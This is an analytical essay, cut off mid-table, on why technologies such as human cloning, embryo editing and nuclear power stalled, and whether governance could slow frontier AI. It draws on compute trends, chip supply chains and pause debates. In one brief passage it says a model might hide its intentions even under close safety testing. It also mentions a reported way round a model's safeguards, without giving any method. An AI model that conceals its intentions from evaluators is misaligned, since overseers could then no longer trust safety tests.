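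If Congress had dropped the rider in 2020, an American clinic might by now have treated a few couples who had no alternative. Editing against common diseases would almost certainly still not exist. The science is therefore the decisive obstacle to widespread use, and weak demand is a further obstacle for single-gene diseases. If the start-ups succeed in the laboratory, the law could become the decisive obstacle within a decade. The bans may also have slowed the science by keeping investors away, but nobody has measured this effect the way Furman and colleagues did for stem cells.

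### Human cloning

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a cell from the animal they want to copy. If the egg develops, the result is a younger identical twin. In 1971 James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, predicted in *The Atlantic* that a cloned human would probably be born within 20 to 50 years. His prediction began to look cautious in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In 2001 two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos, said they expected to clone a baby within about two years. A company linked to a religious sect claimed to have done so in 2002 but never produced evidence. Watson's 50 years ended in 2021 without a confirmed human clone. Branwen remarks that everyone assumed human cloning would have happened long ago.

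Governments responded to Dolly within days. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning in March 1997, and the Council of Europe adopted a treaty against it in January 1998. The UK passed a ban in 2001. The US House of Representatives twice voted for a national ban, but the Senate could not agree whether it should also cover cloned embryos made only for research. Several states passed their own bans, and the FDA said any attempt would need its approval. Many countries had no law on human cloning, so a determined doctor could have found a place to attempt it.

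The technique was not ready for people. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and many other cloned animals died before or soon after birth. Scientists did not obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013, 16 years after they announced Dolly, and those embryos were only a few days old. Monkeys are a closer guide to human pregnancy. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported transferring 181 embryos cloned from adult monkey cells to 42 females. Two babies were born, and both soon died. The team had more success with cells from a fetus, which produced two healthy monkeys from 79 embryos, but cloning from fetal cells does not copy an adult.

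Dog cloning began with similar odds. In 2005 South Korean scientists transferred 1,095 embryos to 123 dogs to produce one surviving puppy. Companies kept trying, success rates rose, and an American firm now clones pets for about $50,000. Dog owners were willing to pay for copies, and the law let companies learn from many failed pregnancies. No ethics committee would allow doctors to learn that way on women and babies. In human cloning, the ethical and technical obstacles therefore reinforced each other, because researchers could not make the technique safe without first trying it while it was dangerous.

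Demand was also weak. Branwen points out that a clone would be genetically related to at most one of the parents who raised it, and possibly to neither. Infertile couples could usually turn to IVF or to donated eggs or sperm, which were safer and socially accepted. Polls have consistently found that large majorities of Americans consider human cloning morally wrong. A rich eccentric might still have paid for a clone, as Antinori and Zavos evidently hoped, but such customers would not have supported an industry.

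Danger, legal bans and weak demand all held back human cloning, and removing any one of them would probably have changed little. Without the bans, the procedure would still have been too dangerous for a reputable doctor to attempt. If it had been safe, most rich countries would still have banned it, and few people would have wanted it. The danger probably mattered most in the first two decades, because it deterred doctors even in countries where cloning was legal.

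## How to tell which obstacle was decisive

Supporters of all four explanations can agree that danger, legal bans and weak demand stood in the way of human cloning. They disagree about what would have happened without one of these obstacles. Someone who blames regulation for a stall claims that the technology would have arrived sooner under looser rules, even if the science, the money and people's attitudes had stayed the same. Nobody can test this directly, but some kinds of evidence help.

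Such obstacles can cause long delays even if determinists are right that they matter little in the end. The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and philosophy, quotes an argument that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose now. Even if that is true, a technology forecast for 2020 could arrive in 2060, making the forecast wrong by forty years.

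### The last-requirement model

In a simple model, a technology has four requirements and arrives when the last of them is in place:

T = max(science, approval, funding, acceptance)

Each term is a year. Science is the year researchers can make the technology work, and approval is the year the law allows people to use it. Funding is the year someone will pay for it. Acceptance is the year enough researchers, doctors or customers are willing to take part.

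Suppose a new treatment clears the science obstacle in 2012, approval in 2015, funding in 2008 and acceptance in 2005. It therefore arrives in 2015. The table shows what would have happened if one of these obstacles had never existed.

| Obstacle removed | Arrival | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2015 | – |
| Approval | 2012 | 3 |
| Science | 2015 | 0 |
| Funding | 2015 | 0 |
| Approval and science | 2008 | 7 |

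Approval is the decisive obstacle, but removing it gains only three years, because the treatment would not have worked before 2012. Solving the scientific problem earlier gains nothing on its own. Removing both obstacles gains seven years, more than the two separate gains added together. If the scientific problem had been solved in 2015, the same year as approval, removing either obstacle alone would have gained nothing, so neither would have been decisive. Human cloning seems close to this situation.

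The same arithmetic applies to new restrictions. If regulators would otherwise have approved the treatment in 2005, a rule that postpones approval by ten years delays the treatment by only three, and a rule that postpones approval by five years does not delay the treatment at all.

Forecasters don't know these dates in advance, and they tend to be too optimistic when there are several requirements. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US government's audit office, gives the example of a building project that can't finish until both its electrical and plumbing tests are complete. If each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. Adding a third test reduces it to 22%, and a fourth would reduce it to 13%. These figures assume the tests are independent. The odds are better if the requirements tend to be met together.

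This may explain part of the gap in Albright's grades. A company in 1967 rarely needed a regulator's permission to sell a computer. Suppose each computing forecast depended on one uncertain requirement and each medical forecast on three independent ones, and every requirement had an 80% chance of being met by 2000. About 80% of the computing forecasts would come true, but only 51% of the medical ones. These numbers are close to Albright's, but that proves little, because nobody has counted the uncertain requirements behind each forecast. Still, forecasters could have judged each requirement equally well in both fields and done much worse in medicine.

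### When obstacles feed each other

The model treats the four dates as independent, but in real cases they often aren't. Suppose a treatment needs 12 years of research, and investors won't fund it until regulators have set out a route to approval. If regulators do this in 2005 instead of 1995, the treatment works in 2017 instead of 2007. Each year of regulatory delay sets the treatment back a year, even though the science finishes last. A historian who saw scientists still struggling in 2016, eleven years after regulators had acted, would probably blame the science.

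A forecaster needs to know whether a technology's requirements can be met at the same time or only one after another. Delays add up when each requirement has to wait for the one before, but otherwise a delay to one may not delay the technology.

Some obstacles form a feedback loop, as with the objections to geoengineering experiments and the rising cost of American reactors. Removing such an obstacle early may achieve far more than removing it decades later, so we can clearly say which obstacle was decisive only for a particular change at a particular time.

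A setback can also speed up part of the work, as when Jesse Gelsinger's death pushed James Wilson towards safer vectors.

### Four tests

Economists have a similar problem when they try to work out what is holding back a poor country's growth. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, describe four signs that a shortage of skills is the main constraint. Skilled workers should earn unusually high wages, investment should rise when skills become more plentiful, employers should be trying to get around the shortage, and industries that need many skilled workers should be rare.

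For stalled technologies, the most useful test is whether the technology arrived in countries with looser rules. If it did, the science was evidently good enough. If it didn't, the result is harder to interpret, because those countries may have lacked good laboratories, or companies may have needed American or European customers to recover their costs. Attempts to get round a rule are also informative. When British couples send their embryos' data to an American company, the obstacle is clearly the law.

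Another test is whether technical measures, such as success rates or costs, kept improving during the stall. If the technology arrived soon after these measures reached a usable level, the scientific obstacle was probably decisive. If they had reached that level long before, another obstacle probably was. A measure that did not improve is ambiguous, since the problem may have been too hard or nobody may have been working on it.

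Timing can also help identify the decisive obstacle. If progress resumes after a technical fix, that suggests the science was the obstacle, and if it resumes after a rule change, that suggests the rule was. But one coincidence of dates is weak evidence, because progress on a single technical bottleneck can also come suddenly, as in McNerney's model.

American nuclear power is now going through such a test. The NRC (2026) has issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in a year. The latest is for four small reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. It is the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). The journalist August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that NRC staff finished the safety review a month early, but that Dow has not yet decided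 to build the plant.

The NRC did most of this review under its old rules. According to Newsroom America, the first major change to reactor rules under the 2025 executive order came on 22 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Texas permit. The NRC had only proposed its broader overhaul that September. Demand is also changing. Patteson (2026) reports in *Trump celebrates nuclear developers who hit deadline for new reactors* that politicians of both parties want nuclear power to meet AI's growing need for electricity. If companies now build reactors, either faster permits or stronger demand could be the reason. Even if they don't, the old rules may still have caused the original stall, because the industry has not recovered the experience it lost.

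The last test is whether well-funded actors tried and failed. If they also had legal permission, the science was probably the obstacle. Without such an attempt, lack of money is hard to rule out, because more money would help almost any project a little. Economists have the same trouble when they study what limits growth. *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, calls the difficulty of disproving a finance constraint one of the thorniest findings from more than a decade of practice.

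### The tests applied

The table applies the tests to six technologies. High confidence means a good comparison supports the verdict and no test clearly contradicts it. Medium confidence means a serious rival explanation remains, and low confidence means the verdict is mostly a guess.

| Technology | Arrived under looser rules? | Improved during the stall? | What restarted progress? | Well-funded failures? | Decisive obstacle | Confidence |
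|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Italy and Germany | Yes, in France | Already worked | Nothing yet | No | Law | High |
| Nuclear power, United States | Yes, under more stable rules | Already worked, but costs rose | Too early to tell | Yes, on cost | Changing rules, made worse by poor management | Medium |
| Solar geoengineering | No, though few countries forbade it | Hardly anyone worked on it | Weaker norms against research | No | Norms for research; unclear for deployment | High for research, low for deployment |
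| Gene therapy | Once, in China, with little effect | Yes | Better vectors | Yes | Science | High |
| Embryo selection | Yes, in the United States | Yes | No stall in the US; no change in the UK | No | Law in the UK; the burden of IVF in the US | High for the UK, medium for the US |
| Heritable embryo editing | No known lawful use | Yes | Nothing yet | Too early to tell | Science for wide use; law for a few couples | Medium |
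| Human cloning | No, though many countries had no ban | Yes, in animals | Nothing yet | No | None alone | Medium |

The tests are most informative when one country allowed a technology that another banned, and least informative when hardly anyone has tried to use the technology. For example, nobody knows whether a government would have deployed geoengineering if scientists had spent the past forty years studying it, because no government has had a tested system to accept or refuse.

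Confidence in the American nuclear power case is only medium because the comparison countries, France and China, differed from the United States in more than their rules. Their governments were also determined to build reactors, and their rules were more stable but not necessarily more lenient.

Money is not the decisive obstacle in any row of the table, but this reflects the choice of technologies. Money would probably have been decisive for drugs to prevent cancer, since Budish and colleagues found that companies avoid long trials. The verdict on gene therapy covers the field's whole history, and money now matters more for some very rare diseases.

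### The cases missing from the record

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that people underestimate how common technological restraint has been. They remember the dangerous weapons that states built, while unfinished projects survive as footnotes or leave no public record. When people do come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

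His examples include a ten-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", weapons meant to spread radioactive material. People in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries, and if his account is right, the decisive obstacle was their mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.

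Critics reply that people abandoned many of the technologies on Maas's list for ordinary technical or economic reasons. They particularly dispute his account of early electric cars. In 1900 American manufacturers offered petrol, electric and steam cars in similar numbers, but within a decade petrol had won. Maas attributes this to culture, arguing that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. His critics think the limits of batteries are a much more likely explanation. The energy a battery can store per kilogram has risen about fivefold since 1990 alone, so batteries in 1910 must have stored very little for their weight.

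Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) tested these explanations in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, using data on more than 36,000 American car models. They estimated how manufacturers' choice of technology depended on local conditions, including access to electricity. In their model, if power grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier, most manufacturers would have favoured electric cars, especially in big cities. They wrote in Scientific American that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance, and had an average range of about 90 miles in the 1910s.

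This is only a statistical model's estimate, but it addresses the right question: what would have happened otherwise. It suggests that both sides were partly wrong. Electric cars were not hopelessly inferior, but nobody decided to hold them back, so they are a poor example of restraint. They also depended on electricity being available where drivers needed it, a requirement the four-part model leaves out.

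Maas's list also includes the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme, but its AI cuts were mostly a response to poor results, which is not restraint in the usual sense. Maas accepts that states dropped some projects because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political infighting. He sees real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases.

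People can also mistake a practical decision for a principled one. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he presented the decision as a step towards peace, but his advisers also thought the weapons had little military value. Governments have a reason to describe giving up such weapons as restraint.

Forgotten cases of restraint make restraint look rarer than it was, while infeasible technologies mistaken for restraint make it look more common. Nobody has measured either error, but suppose historians know of 100 technologies that someone had a strong reason to pursue, of which 90 went ahead and 10 seem to be cases of restraint. The apparent rate of restraint is 10%. If two more cases were forgotten for each known one, the true rate is 30 out of 120, or 25%. If instead half of the known cases were really infeasible, it is 5 out of 95, or about 5%. If both errors occurred,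 and half of the forgotten cases were also infeasible, it is 15 out of 105, or about 14%.

### How the choice of cases sets the base rate

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. Here, it is how often people hold back from a technology they had reason to pursue. That rate depends heavily on which cases forecasters include.

People call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread through much of the economy. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman looks mainly at general-purpose technologies, such as printing and electricity, so he was almost bound to conclude, as he does, that technologies spread by default.

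AI Impacts has the opposite problem, because its researchers collect possible cases of restraint but not cases in which people went ahead. They find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then investigate the promising ones. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint happens.

The apparent success rate of restraint also depends on whether one counts countries or technologies. Maas reports that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If the ten countries known to have built a bomb are among these, roughly 70% of the programmes did not produce one. But a count of technologies would include nuclear weapons as a single case in which restraint failed. The 70% figure is relevant to whether a particular country will hold back, but a forecaster who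 wants to know whether anyone will build a technology needs the count of technologies.

Whether restraint counts as successful also depends on the length of time considered. Maas lists Japan's 250-year restriction on firearms as restraint, while Suleyman treats Japan's long isolation from foreign technology as an attempt at containment that eventually failed. Both descriptions are accurate, but a forecaster asking about the next ten years should count a 250-year delay as successful restraint.

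A fair sample would start from a list written before the outcomes were known, and would include the technologies that arrived as well as those that didn't. Researchers would need evidence that somebody had a strong reason to pursue each one. They would also need experts to judge whether each was feasible, ideally without knowing the purpose of the question, because they might otherwise assume that anything nobody built was impossible.

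Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list meets the first of these conditions. About 55 of its hundred forecasts failed. Albright's experts graded the forecasts but didn't sort the failures by cause, which researchers could do by applying the four tests to each failure.

Even then, the result would be imprecise. If restraint caused 5 of the 55 failures, its estimated share would be 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 20%. Kahn and Wiener also listed only technologies they thought likely and could discuss in public. Old grant applications, patent files and declassified military plans would add proposals they left out, including some of the abandoned weapons that Maas thinks people have forgotten.

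## Whether the cases suggest that governance can slow frontier AI

Without a reliable base rate for how often governance slows a technology, a forecaster has to ask which features made some technologies easier to slow than others, and whether AI shares them. People who disagree about slowing AI often cite the same cases, especially nuclear power and human cloning, but draw opposite conclusions.

### The argument that ordinary regulation could slow AI

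An ordinary regulator made new nuclear plants uneconomic in the United States while the rest of the economy kept growing. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the nuclear case study for AI Impacts, imagines telling someone in 1978 that the country would build no new plants until 2023. He says that person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger thinks rules could similarly hold back the AI industry alone for about 50 years, without a world government to enforce them.

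Heninger disputes critics' frequent objection that the research would simply move abroad. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that these clusters are so hard to build that they rarely reappear elsewhere after regulation destroys them. During the pandemic, for example, Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective, which he attributes to the West's lead in medical research.

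The earlier cases only partly support Heninger's argument. When some countries restricted work on GM crops and stem cells, much of it went ahead in places that were already good at it. AI work could likewise continue in China if only the United States restricted it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average. Heninger's argument is therefore more convincing for a rule that both countries adopt than for an American rule alone.

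He also argues that AI is easier to regulate than many technologies because several stages of its supply chain depend on one or a few companies for cutting-edge work. This is still true. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features, and three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of chips without other countries' agreement.

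In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists valuable technologies that she thinks people have greatly slowed because of safety or ethical concerns. They include fracking, recreational drugs, human cloning and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. In another of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She also thinks economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume, even when nobody objects to it. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

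Grace presents the list as guesses, and some entries are weak. It includes nuclear weapons, which about ten countries have, and human cloning, which had no single decisive obstacle. Her more useful suggestion is that people tend to dismiss any limit that can't last forever, as if a temporary delay didn't matter.

She also disputes that slowing AI would require a worldwide treaty. Funders can move their money, and scientists can withhold results, as Leo Szilard and other physicists did in the 1940s to avoid helping Germany build a nuclear bomb. Countries with very different cultures have adopted similar limits on technologies such as cloning without first negotiating a common rule.

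### The argument that limits would fail

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) compares a long halt in AI development to the campaign against tax havens. Governments broadly agree on eliminating tax havens, but the havens persist because a country can profit by becoming one. A country that developed AI while others held back would gain far more than a tax haven does. Barnett therefore expects some country to break the pause unless something close to a world government exists to stop it.

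Falling costs would make a halt harder to enforce. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, continued progress would bring the price back down within about a decade. Better algorithms would undermine the ban even faster, and developing them takes only small experiments and shared ideas. He argues that to stop this research, governments would need a global police force with power over what people now consider free speech.

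Recent estimates of software progress make this argument look stronger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, software progress alone would take about a year to offset an elevenfold increase in the cost of compute.

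But this calculation covers the cost of matching an existing model, while the cost of staying at the frontier has risen steeply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A limit on compute could therefore slow the development of better models even if it didn't stop small groups from reproducing last year's. Barnett's ten-year estimate also assumes that chips keep improving under a ban on making them. That seems unlikely because so few companies can make them, and Wright's law predicts that costs fall more slowly when production falls.

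Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* describes how developers might evade a pause that covered only some countries. Illegal laboratories could rent computers abroad, researchers could work remotely for foreign companies, and legal laboratories could exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Even so, Belrose expects AI to advance somewhat more slowly outside the pause than it would without one.

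In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years through legal limits with no fixed end date. But he doubted that such limits could last more than a few decades without a police state.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more doubtful that governance can slow AI. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and so has an interest in the conclusion. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it, and that cloning was easy to restrict because it would take decades to give any country an advantage. They think AI is more like nuclear weapons, which many countries built because nothing else was nearly as powerful.

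Their evidence includes two restrictions that failed. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. Barnett and his co-authors do not estimate how long the British ban delayed industry elsewhere, which a forecaster would want to know. They accept that governments may be able to delay a technology this useful, but not that humanity can forgo it. For forecasts of the next ten years, then, their disagreement with Heninger is smaller than it first appears.

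Matthijs Maas argues in an essay for Verfassungsblog that restraint is more common than people think, but he is also cautious about AI. He thinks restraint was easier when one institution controlled a technology or when the public disliked it, and he considers both conditions absent or weaker for AI. He also says AI lacks many of the features that made it possible to ban certain weapons.

### AI compared with the earlier technologies

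The table compares frontier AI with the earlier cases. The last column is a judgement of how strongly each feature affects the chance of slowing frontier AI.

| Feature | Earlier cases | Frontier AI | Effect on slowing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at each step | None until approval for gene therapy | Companies sell each generation of models | Much harder |
| Speed of testing | Years for a drug trial | Fast for abilities, slow for safety | Harder |
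| Ease of copying | Hard for reactors, easy for seeds | Easy once a model exists | Much harder for existing abilities, slightly harder for new ones |
| Visibility of facilities | High for reactors | High for large data centres, low for what they compute | Somewhat easier |
| Number of leading actors | Dozens of American utilities | A few chip makers and developers | Much easier |
| Military rivalry | Little over GM crops or cloning | Strong | Much harder for a ban, harder for milder limits |
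| Whether blocking deployment starves development | Yes for nuclear power | Partly | Somewhat easier |

The clearest difference between AI and most of the technologies that stalled is the amount of money invested in it. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments of more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, which Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts at nearly three times the level of two years ago. Chang also reports that investors are watching to see when the spending will begin to pay off. If a new rule lowered the returns investors expect, companies might cut spending before the rule had blocked any models.

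AI developers can also learn quickly whether a new model is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Safety is much harder to test, because a model might hide its intentions even under close examination. Barnett therefore doubted that companies required to prove their models safe could do so within six months, or perhaps even within decades. Fast capability tests would do little to help a company meet such a requirement.

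Other developers soon catch up with the leaders. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap may be wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. Once people have downloaded a model, no government can take it back, so rules against an existing ability soon become hard to enforce.

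However, followers catch up partly by copying. In a technique called distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example in which the smaller model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed only about 3% of its training compute. If the leaders stopped making better models, followers would have no better models to distil. Heninger likewise thinks preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread.

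The largest AI data centres are hard to hide because they need nearly a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The largest known one, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Individual chips are easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing capacity but less than half of the Memphis site's. Inspectors would also struggle to tell what a data centre was doing. AI Impacts points out that training an AI model may look much like updating a search engine.

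The small number of companies involved is the best reason to think governments could slow AI. Nvidia designed the chips that provide about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that five companies owned 71% of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The leaders of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, so a cut in supply would affect them almost immediately. The main exception is China's Huawei, whose chips come from a separate supply chain and made up about 6% of the total in 2025.

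Rivalry between the United States and China is a common reason for doubting that either would hold back. Grace uses a simple game to examine this. Two countries each decide whether to build powerful AI, at a cost of one unit. A country that builds alone takes ten units from the other. However, if either country builds, there is a probability p that the AI destroys everything, which costs both countries ten units. If the other country holds back, the expected payoff from building is:

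9 − 20p

If the other country holds back, holding back as well is worth zero, so building is the better choice only if p is below 45%. If the other country builds, building too is the better choice unless p is above 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each country does best by doing whatever the other does.

The typical machine-learning researcher in a survey that Grace cites gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. With these payoffs, that is low enough for both countries to race. But Grace made up the payoffs to illustrate the argument. If governments counted destruction as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%. Rivalry therefore doesn't rule out mutual restraint, but both governments would have to take the danger seriously and be able to check each other's actions.

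It is less clear whether limits on selling AI would also slow its development. Chips and computing time make up 54 to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown. A company that couldn't sell its models would have to find that money elsewhere. Google and Meta could use their advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on AI customers and investors. AI Impacts is very uncertain about the effect, because developers might be able to make dangerous systems more capable without deploying them widely, or might learn what they need from selling safer ones.

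### What the record of computing can show

AI is closer to computing than to medicine or nuclear power on several of these features. Most of the 1967 computing forecasts came true, but no government tried hard to slow computing, and the US military and NASA bought most of the early integrated circuits. Because computing advanced with government support, its record is only weak evidence that AI would arrive on schedule if governments seriously resisted it.

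The objection is right, but the record is still of some use. Computing's history suggests that neither the science nor a lack of money is likely to stall AI for long, although AI research did lose much of its funding twice. If so, a rule that developers can't evade could easily become the decisive obstacle. In the last-requirement model, a rule causes its full delay only if everything else is ready. Rapid progress makes evasion easier over time, but it also means that each year of effective regulation delays more progress.

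The encryption case is the closest to a direct test, since the US government tried to restrict one part of computing and failed. But encryption software runs on ordinary computers and anyone could copy it over the internet, while training a frontier model requires huge numbers of scarce chips. The failure is therefore better evidence about restricting downloadable models than about restricting the training of new ones.

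### A ban, a pause, a slower rate or a changed direction

People often use "slowing AI" to mean several things. A ban would forbid models above some level of capability indefinitely, while a pause would forbid them for a limited time. Developers could also continue more slowly, or put more of their effort into less dangerous kinds of AI.

The earlier cases provide little support for a lasting worldwide ban. Italy could abandon nuclear power by itself, but one remaining frontier developer would be enough to keep AI advancing. The most successful bans, on human cloning and heritable embryo editing, covered technologies with little immediate profit or military value. A ban on frontier AI would need to include at least the United States and China. If only American developers stopped, Chinese developers would match today's best American models in about seven months at their recent pace, though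 their lag has ranged from four to fourteen months since 2023. Catching up might take longer if they rely on copying American advances.

A pause is more plausible, but its length is hard to predict. As Barnett points out, scientists soon lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, while the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a treaty five years later that still bans tests in the atmosphere. After the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI pause might also last longer than planned if ending it required proof of safety.

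A short pause would probably delay AI by less than its own length. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains that a six-month pause on training large models would not slow hardware progress, and that companies might need those months to prepare their next model anyway. Large data centres take about two years to build. If construction continued during the pause, developers would have about as much compute afterwards as if there had been no pause. The delay would be longer if the pause also led investors to withdraw.

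Governments could slow the rate of progress by limiting compute. Suppose they froze the compute allowed for each training run at today's level. Without the freeze, training compute would grow by a factor g each year, and better software would make it go s times as far. If a model's ability depends on the logarithm of the two combined, the freeze multiplies the time needed for any given advance by:

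1 + log(g)/log(s)

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth stopped but software kept improving tenfold a year, an advance that would have taken three years would take about five. Epoch AI's range for software progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. The same advance would take about ten years at the low end and just over four at the high end. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates an even faster rate for developers matching abilities that others have already reached.

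The formula assumes that software would improve just as fast under the freeze, but some improvements work better at larger scales. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If much software progress depends on scale, a freeze would cause a longer delay. But Epoch AI also notes that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which suggests a shorter delay.

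Limiting the total number of chips would slow frontier AI less directly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), frontier developers could expand for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's compute. If chip production stopped growing, they might outbid other users and keep training larger models, so most of the early delay would affect those other users.

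Changing the direction of AI would require the least sacrifice, because companies could keep selling products. After Asilomar, biologists continued most of their experiments but used weakened bacteria for the riskier ones. Grace suggests moving money from building larger models to understanding how they work. Drago also rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed path and thinks such steering is achievable (*Technocalvinism*). People can also change how they use a technology after it has spread. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) gives the example of American school districts that banned phones after evidence emerged that social media harmed teenagers' mental health. Those bans did not stop companies from developing better phones, and AI developers could likewise obey strict rules on how people use their models and still release the next one on schedule.

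## What AI rules have changed so far, and how to forecast their effect

AI developers have so far kept releasing better models at their usual pace or faster, despite several new rules. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no sign that governments have slowed the progress of the most advanced models. Governments may have slowed some Chinese developers, but those companies were already behind.

### Whether the frontier has slowed

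Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set a record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 168 on 12 November 2026. Given the usual scatter around the line, a record-setting model on that date had a 90% chance of scoring between 164.5 and 174. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, at the top of this range and about five months ahead of the line.

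A forecaster who checked at the end of August would instead have found the record below the line, which stood at 165. No model had beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June. But lulls like this are normal. OpenAI's o1 held the record for more than three months from December 2024.

A real slowdown would also take a while to show up in the index. The bottom of the 90% range is about 3.5 points below the line. If a rule halved the pace to 7 points a year, new records would fall below the range after about six months, or after about a year if it cut the pace by a quarter. The index is therefore good evidence that older rules have not had a large effect on the frontier, but it provides little evidence yet about rules that began this autumn.

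A technical advance could also hide a rule's effect. Reasoning models, for example, more than doubled the pace of progress. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI looked for such accelerations in four measures. One was the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, as calculated by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Researchers could use the same method to look for a slowdown, but if a rule slowed progress by 3 points a year while a new technique sped it up by 3, they would find no change.

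### A frontier model withdrawn for 19 days

The US government has already forced one company to withdraw its best model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, officials ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

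The officials did not explain their concern in detail, but Anthropic believed they had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July.

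The order shows that a government can stop deployment within hours when a company runs its models on servers it controls. There is no sign that it slowed development. Anthropic released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, during the suspension, and Claude Opus 5 in late July. But 19 days is too short to show whether a long loss of sales would have forced the company to cut research.

### Export controls and Chinese developers

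The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. One way to look for an effect is to compare the best Chinese models with Epoch AI's line. The table shows how many months passed between the line reaching each model's score and that model's release.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | 2 |
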